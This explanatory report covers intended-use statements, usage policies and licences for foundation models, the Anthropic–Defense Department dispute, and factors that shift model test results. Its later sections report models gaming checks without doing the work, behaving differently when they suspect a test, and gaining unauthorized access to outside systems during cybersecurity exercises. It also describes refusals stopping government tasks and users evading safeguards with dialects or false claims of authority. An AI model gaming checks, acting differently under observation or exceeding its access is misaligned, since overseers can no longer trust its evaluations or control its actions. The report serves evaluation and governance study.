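Engineers of self-driving vehicles define an **operational design domain**, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) describes as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only within a defined geographical area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain determines what to test. ASAM, an automotive standards organization, explains that a system for dry, four-lane divided motorways will meet different situations from a shuttle that shares city streets with cyclists.

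Safety guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to drive well within its domain, detect when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, it may have to restrict the domain further.

Much of this also applies to a product built on a foundation model. The benefits system could identify the language of each question and pass appeals, and anything outside its five languages, to a caseworker without drafting a reply. If the Vietnamese drafts are unreliable and the developer cannot fix them, the developer can remove Vietnamese from the statement.

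Language tasks can also have precise limits. Mock and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model read a description of someone flipping a coin and had to say which side ended up on top. The domain was limited to descriptions with at most two flips.

Few tasks have a boundary that a program can measure. For example, no instrument measures whether a question about a shared household is too complicated for the model. Users also change the subject, so a conversation that starts with child benefit may end with a request for help in leaving a violent partner.

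Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to systematically describe the possible inputs to a foundation model itself. The nearest equivalent is a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive everywhere, and iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* lists the domain of such a vehicle as unlimited. An unlimited domain doesn't help testers choose what to test.

### The objection that a general-purpose model has no intended use

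Somebody chooses a purpose for a device, a body of drug evidence or a car before testing it. The main objection to intended-use statements for foundation models is that these models have no such chosen purpose to state. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) raised this problem while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The draft relied on each AI system's purpose to classify it as low or high risk, but general-purpose systems "lack a particular intended purpose".

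Mock and colleagues extend the objection, arguing that a developer can prove specific applications trustworthy, but never a foundation model in general. One reason is that developers cannot test every task. Another is that improving one quality can worsen another, as when a more accurate model is harder to explain, and which quality matters more depends on the application. The same function can also carry very different risks in different applications. Software that recognizes people in camera images might switch on a porch light or help run a driverless train.

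The Act's final text reflects this difficulty. It classifies AI systems as high-risk largely according to their intended purpose, but it defines a general-purpose model by its abilities. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that in 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed using intent there too, to cover systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". The European Parliament preferred to cover systems that people can adapt to uses for which the systems were not specifically designed. The final definition, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, is closer to the Parliament's approach. It refers to a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

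A general-purpose model may still have no specific purpose after it is made into a product. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the Act distinguishes models from systems and, separately, specific purposes from general ones. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject is a complete system with a general purpose.

A foundation model can have intended uses even though, as the objection shows, it has no single purpose. Its developer decides which abilities to train, which customers to pursue and which examples to put on its website. The developer can write those decisions down, as the AI Act's documentation rules already require for intended tasks. It is still hard to write a statement that is accurate about the model's breadth and also useful. Developers and regulators have three main options.

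A developer can group uses into perhaps a dozen classes, such as summarizing documents, drafting correspondence or writing code, and test a sample from each. The list is manageable and describes the product as customers buy it. But one class can include uses with very different stakes. "Drafting correspondence" covers both a birthday invitation and a letter about someone's disability benefit. The developer can reduce this problem by stating for each class how serious a mistake may be and what review it assumes, much as the FDA draft separates consequence from influence. Even then, good results on a sample of ordinary letters would be little evidence of how well the model writes benefits letters in Arabic.

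A developer can state only the uses it has tested. This ties every claim to evidence, as when a car developer restricts its vehicle to conditions in which it can show the vehicle is safe. But a car can be built not to start outside those conditions, while a general-purpose model will usually attempt whatever people ask. A short list of tested uses could therefore be accurate and still tell readers little about how people use the model. It would also reward a developer for leaving out popular but risky uses. A better statement would list tested uses, expected but untested uses, and unsuitable uses separately, and leave enforceable bans to the usage policy. Readers could then see which expected uses haven't been tested.

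The duty to describe the intended use in full can move to whoever builds the product. The company that builds the benefits tool can write that description because it knows the languages, the caseworkers and the rules. The FDA leans this way for medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which is not official guidance, makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device rather than the foundation model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

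However, the builder may know too little about the model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device companies may have limited access to a model developer's proprietary information, even though the model can affect when a device refuses to answer. The FDA has asked whether model developers could voluntarily file this information with it in confidence. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a filing would not authorize the model for any medical use. Developers could also decline to file.

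Knowing the product also doesn't settle how to test it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticizes the FDA paper for not explaining how companies should set the design requirements from which they derive pass marks. Mock and colleagues worry that products based on foundation models are so quick to build that their makers may skip quality checks. When a developer offers its own chatbot to the public, it is the builder, so it cannot pass the duty to anyone else.

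The most workable arrangement combines the three. The model's developer would list classes of use, mark which ones it has tested and under what conditions, and name the uses it considers unsuitable. Whoever builds a product for a particular purpose would add the full description and test against it. The limitation is that a general chatbot would still have no full description, so its developer would have to rely on the classes and on what it learns about actual use.

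### Common faults and how to spot them

The most common fault is probably a list of uses so broad that it excludes nothing. To check for this, a reader can think of five things a stranger might ask the model to do, at least two of them risky, and see whether the statement rules any out. A long list isn't necessarily precise, since "research, education, business and creative work" covers at least as much as "text generation". Smith and colleagues warn against exaggerating how general a model is, because people may then use it in a field where it works less well or does more harm. They describe the same danger for a model released without a statement.

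Marketing can also contradict the statement, so a reader can compare it with the product page, demonstrations and customer stories. If the benefits statement requires a caseworker to read every draft, but the brochure says citizens will get an answer within seconds at any hour, one of them is wrong. Under a rule like the US device rule, the brochure would count as evidence of what the company intends.

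A similar conflict can arise with the training data. Smith and colleagues advise developers to check that the intended use is compatible with the terms under which they obtained their data. For example, if the statement offers a model for commercial use but the data licence allows only research, a reader can spot the conflict by comparing the two, whereas test scores would not reveal it.

Missing information about users is easier to overlook, because a statement can look complete without it. For example, "Summarization, translation and question answering" names three tasks but no users. One way to check is to imagine two very different users, such as a tax lawyer and a twelve-year-old, and ask whether the developer considers the model suitable for both. If the statement doesn't make this clear, readers can't tell whether the developer tested the model with the right people.

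## How usage policies and licences restrict what a model may be used for

A developer can use an intended-use statement to warn people against a use, but the statement doesn't bind them. A usage policy becomes binding once the developer includes it in the terms of service or licence, though it doesn't describe where the model works well.

Some developers publish an intended-use statement for a model but no acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, lists seven such models, including GPT-NeoX-20B from the research group EleutherAI. According to its model card, GPT-NeoX-20B "cannot be used for human-facing interactions without supervision", but its licence does not restrict use. A company that ran an unsupervised helpline on the model would be ignoring the card without breaking any agreement.

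### Four classes of use

Together, the two documents sort uses into four classes. The examples below are for an imaginary text model sold for office work.

| Class | The developer's position | Example | If someone does it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Presents the model as suitable, ideally with test results | Summarizing business reports in English | This is the expected use |
| Permitted but untested | Has neither tested the use nor advised against it | Translating a school's allergy instructions into Tagalog | Nobody has broken a rule or ignored a warning |
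| Discouraged | Warns that the model is unsuitable | Running a helpline with nobody supervising | The user has ignored a warning |
| Forbidden | Bans the use in a policy or licence | Writing phishing emails | The developer can close the account or go to court |

The second class is the largest because the other three contain only what someone has listed. Even the longest policy in Klyman's sample lists only 69 kinds of forbidden use.

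Permitted but untested use is also the hardest to govern. The school in the example hasn't violated anything, so the developer has no grounds to intervene and probably never hears about the translation. The school has no test result showing that the model confuses two kinds of nut. A developer could forbid every use it hasn't tested, but that would immediately put most of its customers in breach, and the developer would be unlikely to enforce the rule. More realistically, it could look for untested uses that are both common and risky, then test them or warn against them.

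### What 30 policies forbid

Klyman took an existing list of foundation model developers and looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence for its main model, then in any separate document that either of these made binding. The search produced policies from 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States, as of April 2024. Klyman read every policy line by line to build a list of forbidden uses, then reread them all to record which uses each policy named. The final list had 127 categories.

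Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates named only 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child sexual abuse material in 21, political content in 9, and weapons and surveillance in 7 each. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, since more of them name misinformation than child sexual abuse material. The counts are weak evidence for this because all 30 policies also ban illegal content, which covers child sexual abuse material whether or not a policy names it.

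A short policy can still be strict. Klyman counted a category only where the wording was nearly identical, so one broad ban could count for less than five narrow ones.

Klyman also measured the similarity of each pair of policies as the share of the 127 categories that both name or both omit. Anthropic's policy scored below 0.6 against those of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service distributes, so it differed from each on at least 51 categories. Amazon would therefore need to enforce several quite different sets of rules. High scores are less informative. TII's policy names 6 categories and the policy of Together, an American company, names 7, so the two would agree on at least 114 of the 127, or about 90%, even if they shared no prohibitions.

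Developers revise these policies often. OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in July Meta began letting people use the outputs of its Llama 3.1 model to improve other AI models. In December 2024, Google clarified that customers may automate decisions in high-risk areas such as employment and healthcare if a human supervises. In September 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign and lobbying content to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

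The Google and OpenAI rules restrict the circumstances in which a model may be used rather than the subjects it may be used for. This suits a general-purpose model, because the same answer may be safe for a doctor to read and risky for a patient. But such rules are hard to enforce, since a developer can rarely tell from a prompt whether a doctor will read the answer.

### How developers enforce their policies

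A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its usage policy without going to court, by limiting how many requests a user can make or closing the user's account. It first has to detect the violation, which usually means monitoring what people type, and that reduces their privacy somewhat.

Outsiders know little about how often developers enforce their policies. Klyman cites a 2024 collection of transparency reports in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general details of enforcement, 8 whether users could appeal, and 7 whether they gave users a reason. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Account bans can also penalise legitimate research. None of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, so a researcher who probed a model for dangerous behaviour risked losing access to it.

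Developers also build some of the policy into the product by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, smaller programs that detect and block forbidden prompts or answers. Users can get around both, for example with an uncommon dialect or a false claim of authority. Customers who retrain a hosted model on their own examples can weaken its refusals. Stricter filters also block more requests that are harmless.

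Access tiers are meant to reduce that problem by giving vetted customers a less restricted version. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and other companies so that the agency could use the model in a way that suited its work. A public health agency has good reasons to ask questions about pathogens that a filter for the general public would flag.

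A less restricted tier may also leave the developer with less control. Anthropic offers national security agencies a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The court found that the usage policy for the Defense Department's work was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

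The terms for such customers may also differ from the public policy. Klyman notes that companies can negotiate custom contracts, which the public cannot read. A weapons manufacturer might therefore be allowed to do something the published policy forbids, and an outsider would not learn this by comparing that policy with the intended-use statement.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

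Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot cut off their access by closing an account, and usually cannot see what they do with the model. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with further training. The licence is therefore the main remaining way to restrict use.

A **behavioural-use licence** lets people use and modify a model as long as they avoid the conduct it lists. BigScience, an international research group, released its BLOOM language model under one. Meta put similar restrictions in the Llama 2 licence. By the time of Klyman's study, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used that licence. Models with such licences are not strictly open source, because open-source licences cannot restrict what people use the software for.

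In Klyman's sample, developers that publish weights prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that don't. One reason may be that many open developers copy a standard licence with a long list of prohibitions. Klyman also suggests that developers have less to lose by banning a use when they can't enforce the ban. The difference is small compared with the variation within each group, and the sample excludes open developers with no policy.

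Copying a clause can cause problems when the clause is too broad. Llama 2's policy forbids uses related to operating heavy machinery if they present a risk of death or injury, but it doesn't define "heavy machinery". A company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might be in breach, even if the robot only stacked boxes.

It is uncertain whether courts would enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that many may be unenforceable under US law. A copyright licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If model weights and outputs have no human author, copyright may not protect them, in which case the developer has little to license.

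The developer could instead sue for breach of contract. But federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley think it may apply even to works that copyright does not protect because a machine made them. Copyright law could therefore block a developer's contract claim even when the developer has no copyright to assert. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had not tried to enforce their restrictions in court. The two see advantages in the terms being hard to enforce, since unenforceable terms can't discourage research or competition, and they would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

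Even a valid licence may be hard to enforce once a model is passed on. Klyman cites an argument that people who receive a model under these licences have no duty to enforce the terms against anyone they pass it to, and that the original developer cannot sue those later users.

Usage terms can change behaviour without a lawsuit. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and most individuals to comply because they don't want to produce forbidden content. The legal doubts also matter much less for hosted models, where the developer can withdraw access. Neither point applies to a determined criminal who has downloaded the weights, so licences are better at steering law-abiding companies than at preventing deliberate harm.

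### Health: "not for diagnosis"

Only 8 of the 30 policies Klyman examined restricted medical advice. The other 22 generally allowed users to ask about a lump or a rash, whether or not the developer had tested the model's answers.

Developers often state that a product is not for diagnosis, but the model may still behave like a diagnostic tool. Weissman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on clinical scenarios, instructing them to stay within the FDA's guidelines for decision support that does not count as a medical device. Both readily gave device-like advice. The study shows that a written instruction may not be enough to keep a model within a limit. Newer models have since replaced both, so it does not indicate how often today's models exceed such limits.

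In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. The company stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But a user who uploads six months of blood tests and asks why they are always tired is asking for something close to a diagnosis, and the product's design makes that use easy to foresee. Because the US device rule counts design as evidence of intended use, the disclaimer may not be enough to exclude diagnosis.

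A medical disclaimer reminds people to see a doctor, while a strict ban would probably make the model refuse many harmless questions, including some from people who cannot easily get an appointment. But users can't learn from the disclaimer how often the model is wrong about blood tests. To give them that information, the developer has to treat such questions as an expected use and publish results for them.

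### A customer that rejected the limits: Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A developer's restrictions bind a customer only if the customer agrees to them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense rejected two of Anthropic's restrictions.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Department's work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Department had told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

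According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude was not safe for either purpose, based on its training and testing. He said it could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. These are claims about where the model works well, which belong in an intended-use statement, and better tests could in principle change the conclusion. Anthropic also raised two objections that no test result could resolve: existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and giving up the limits would contradict the company's values.

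The Department mainly argued that elected leaders and the military should decide which lawful operations to conduct, and that no supplier should have a veto. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the dispute was more about who could set the limit than about what the Department planned to do.

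Officials also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei replied that the company had no objection to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

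On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

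In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it. She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

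The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. The 2–1 majority held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). It also held that good intentions made no difference under the law.

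The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin's finding was about a model already in place, which cannot change on its own. The appeals court was concerned with the next version, which the Department would eventually need and Anthropic would train. Lin had also considered new versions, observing that the Department tests each one before approving it and that the government's record did not explain why those tests would fail to reveal a problem.

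The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading survives, developers will have a strong reason to drop restrictions for government customers, including restrictions based on poor test results. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its losses from the designation in the billions of dollars.

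The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Lin's ruling struck down the other designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

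## Which conditions change a model's test results

Since nobody can test every combination of language, user and setting, testers have to choose which conditions to vary. The best guide is how much each condition changed results in earlier experiments, and whether it still changes them in recent models.

### Wording and format

Small changes to a prompt's formatting can greatly change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the questions fixed and changed only the layout, such as spacing and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, varied by up to 76 percentage points. The effect persisted in larger models and when prompts included more worked examples. Layouts that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another, so comparing models on a single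 layout could favour one by chance. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found shifts of 30 points from changing the character that separates the worked examples.

Layout matters less in the best recent models, but typing errors still lower their scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the eight models they tested lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

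| Model | Typos and other word-level errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 would probably do better with more reasoning, but word-level errors might still lower its accuracy by nearly as much. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but the average loss from three kinds of word-level error fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

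An average score also hides how often a model's answer to the same question flips between right and wrong. Romanou and colleagues measure this by splitting the variance in correctness into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance between questions of the average Y + average variance of Y within each question.

Suppose two models both score 50%. One gets the same half of the questions right in every version, so none of the variance in its results comes from differences between versions of the same question. The other gets every question right in half of its versions, so all of its variance comes from those differences, and nobody can rely on any of its answers. Differences between versions made up more than a quarter of the total variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. The team ran each version only once,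 so some of that variance is ordinary randomness in the models' output.

Neatly paraphrasing the questions seems to change test results least. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had one model reword 262 questions about choices such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat from the rain, and found no reliable shift in the answers of four other models. Rewording by people may have a larger effect. A language model also wrote the paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, and it may have made the questions tidier than people in a hurry would.

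Moving a problem into a different subject area changes more than rewording it does. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared formal and scientific presentations of a reasoning task in six recent models. The scientific framing affected the three Claude models more than the three GPT models, even though Claude Opus 4.8 reached the target answer in every formal case and GPT-5.5 did so in only 73%. A high score on the formal version therefore doesn't guarantee a similar score on the scientific one.

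Wording can also determine which model looks better. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking. In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration reordered the six open models in 63% of cases. Some pairs of alterations cut the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by about 45%, far more than either did alone. The simplest way to cover these variations is to test with messages that people have actually typed, without correcting their mistakes.

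### Language and dialect

Language can change how a model interprets a text as well as how fluently it writes. *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis (Johnson, 2026), revisits early experiments that gave GPT-3 texts in several languages. In some cases the model's output altered or even reversed the values expressed in the original. The examples are exploratory, so they show that this could happen but not how often. GPT-3 also dates from 2020, so they don't show how large the problem is in a current model.

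A tester has to measure how language affects each model's score, which takes more than translating an English test. Translation changes the wording along with the language, and wording alone can change a score. To separate the two, the tester can also run several English paraphrases. If the English scores differ by only 3 points and the Polish score is 15 points lower, wording is unlikely to explain the gap. Fluent speakers should also check the translated questions, since a clumsy translation can lower a good model's score.

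Accuracy and safety need separate tests in each language. A model might explain a tax rule well in Arabic but also comply with dangerous Arabic requests that it would refuse in English. Requests in an uncommon dialect can get past refusals and filters, so a safety test that uses only the standard written form may make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Length of the exchange

Most benchmarks put the whole task into one message, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same information both ways. In one task, the models had to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-message version, another language model played the user. It first asked only how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight,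 then supplied the numbers in later messages.

The experiment tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds, with ten runs each. Scores were on average 39% lower when a request was split across several messages than when it came in one. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time when it had the whole request at once and 46% of the time when the request came in pieces. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

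The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and Hayashi compared good runs (the 90th-percentile score on each task) with bad runs (the 10th). The good runs got 16% worse on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The gap was still around 30 points after they removed as much randomness as the settings allowed. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. A tester who tries each conversation only once may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a model.

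In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on 627 tasks and found smaller drops for some newer models. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These are absolute differences, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%. Grok 4.5 had the best single-message score but not the smallest drop. The drop also varied by task. It was smallest for summaries and large in every model for database queries and software commands.

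It is less clear why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Li and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" to test whether those replies were misleading them. Average scores rose by only 2.7 points. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, about half of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is a misunderstanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. The dispute matters little to a tester, because the user gets a wrong answer either way.

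Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the performance models lose in longer conversations. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to reach 92–100% of their single-message performance in longer conversations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 gave well-grounded answers to 76 of 100 questions at all three stages of the conversation, while the performance of the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B fell by 98%.

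Results are less reassuring on questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' opening questions but 59.0 by the third, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5, the newer model, scored higher throughout but lost about twice as many points. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

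### Real users

Simulated users may not behave like people. The best evidence comes from a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

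When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who didn't use the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message left out important details. Second, many users failed to put the right condition in their final answer. The models had suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were not good at identifying the correct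 ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions on the same topics, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who got better results than the humans did and whose results only weakly predicted the human ones. The conversation experiments therefore also call for caution, since most of them used simulated users. Laban and Hayashi think their own figures understate the problem because their simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

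The study tested three models that are now old, so it doesn't show whether people do better with current ones. Its participants also acted out symptoms, such as a headache, rather than having them. Neither limit makes an exam score a good substitute for watching people use the product. A developer needs to test a model with the kind of people it recommends the model for, such as members of the public or nurses.

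### Settings and tools

More reasoning usually helps with hard questions, but it can also increase unwanted behavior. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested how often models exploit flaws in a task, for instance by satisfying a check without doing the work. For two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens of reasoning and the high setting 16,000. Higher effort was associated with slightly more exploitation, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models. A tester who uses a different effort setting from the product may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the product exploits such flaws.

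Access to documents or the web can raise a model's scores without making its performance more consistent. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models gave better answers when they could look up documents, but every lookup method still did worse on average when the question arrived over several messages than in one. In one comparison, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on single messages but no higher in conversation.

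Agents' test results also depend on other settings, including the software that passes information between the model and its tools. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) warns that benchmark claims can depend on this set-up, though it doesn't measure by how much. A model update can also change results, so a developer cannot assume that a newer model will pass every test the old one passed. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep exact details intact, such as a long web address they will need later. On tasks of that kind, GPT-5 passed 80% and its successor GPT-5.1 only 47%. On a task that required waiting before trying a service again, GPT-4o passed 80% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never passed because they kept retrying.

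A model needs to be tested both with and without its safeguards. Testers switch them off to find out what the model is capable of, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains for its cybersecurity tests. The results then describe the model rather than the product most customers use. If the model's weights can be downloaded, though, these results may matter more than those with safeguards on, since users can remove the protections.

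In three of those tests, Claude models gained access to real systems. Anthropic later ran the records through its product safeguards. The filters for cybersecurity misuse would have blocked all three attacks. A separate filter that checks each action proposed by Anthropic's coding agent would have denied 66% of the actions in one case, 55% in another and 7% in the third. A safeguard's results can vary this much between incidents, so it needs testing on more than one kind.

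### Test setting and real setting

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real conversations. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

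Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking unprompted about being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the records from one safety evaluation. The model may have considered it in more of them, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers.

The evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In robot-control simulations, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion causes the difference, simulations make robots look safer than they are. But suspicion may arise mostly in blatantly dangerous tasks, which the model would refuse anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall.

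Experiments that directly alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested have also produced conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment where inserting thoughts about being tested made little difference to open reasoning models, and another where such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Bharadwaj, on the AI Alignment Forum, describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which newer open models mentioned tests more often and looked safer as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

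A model that treats its surroundings as a test may also behave worse, because its actions seem to have no consequences. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

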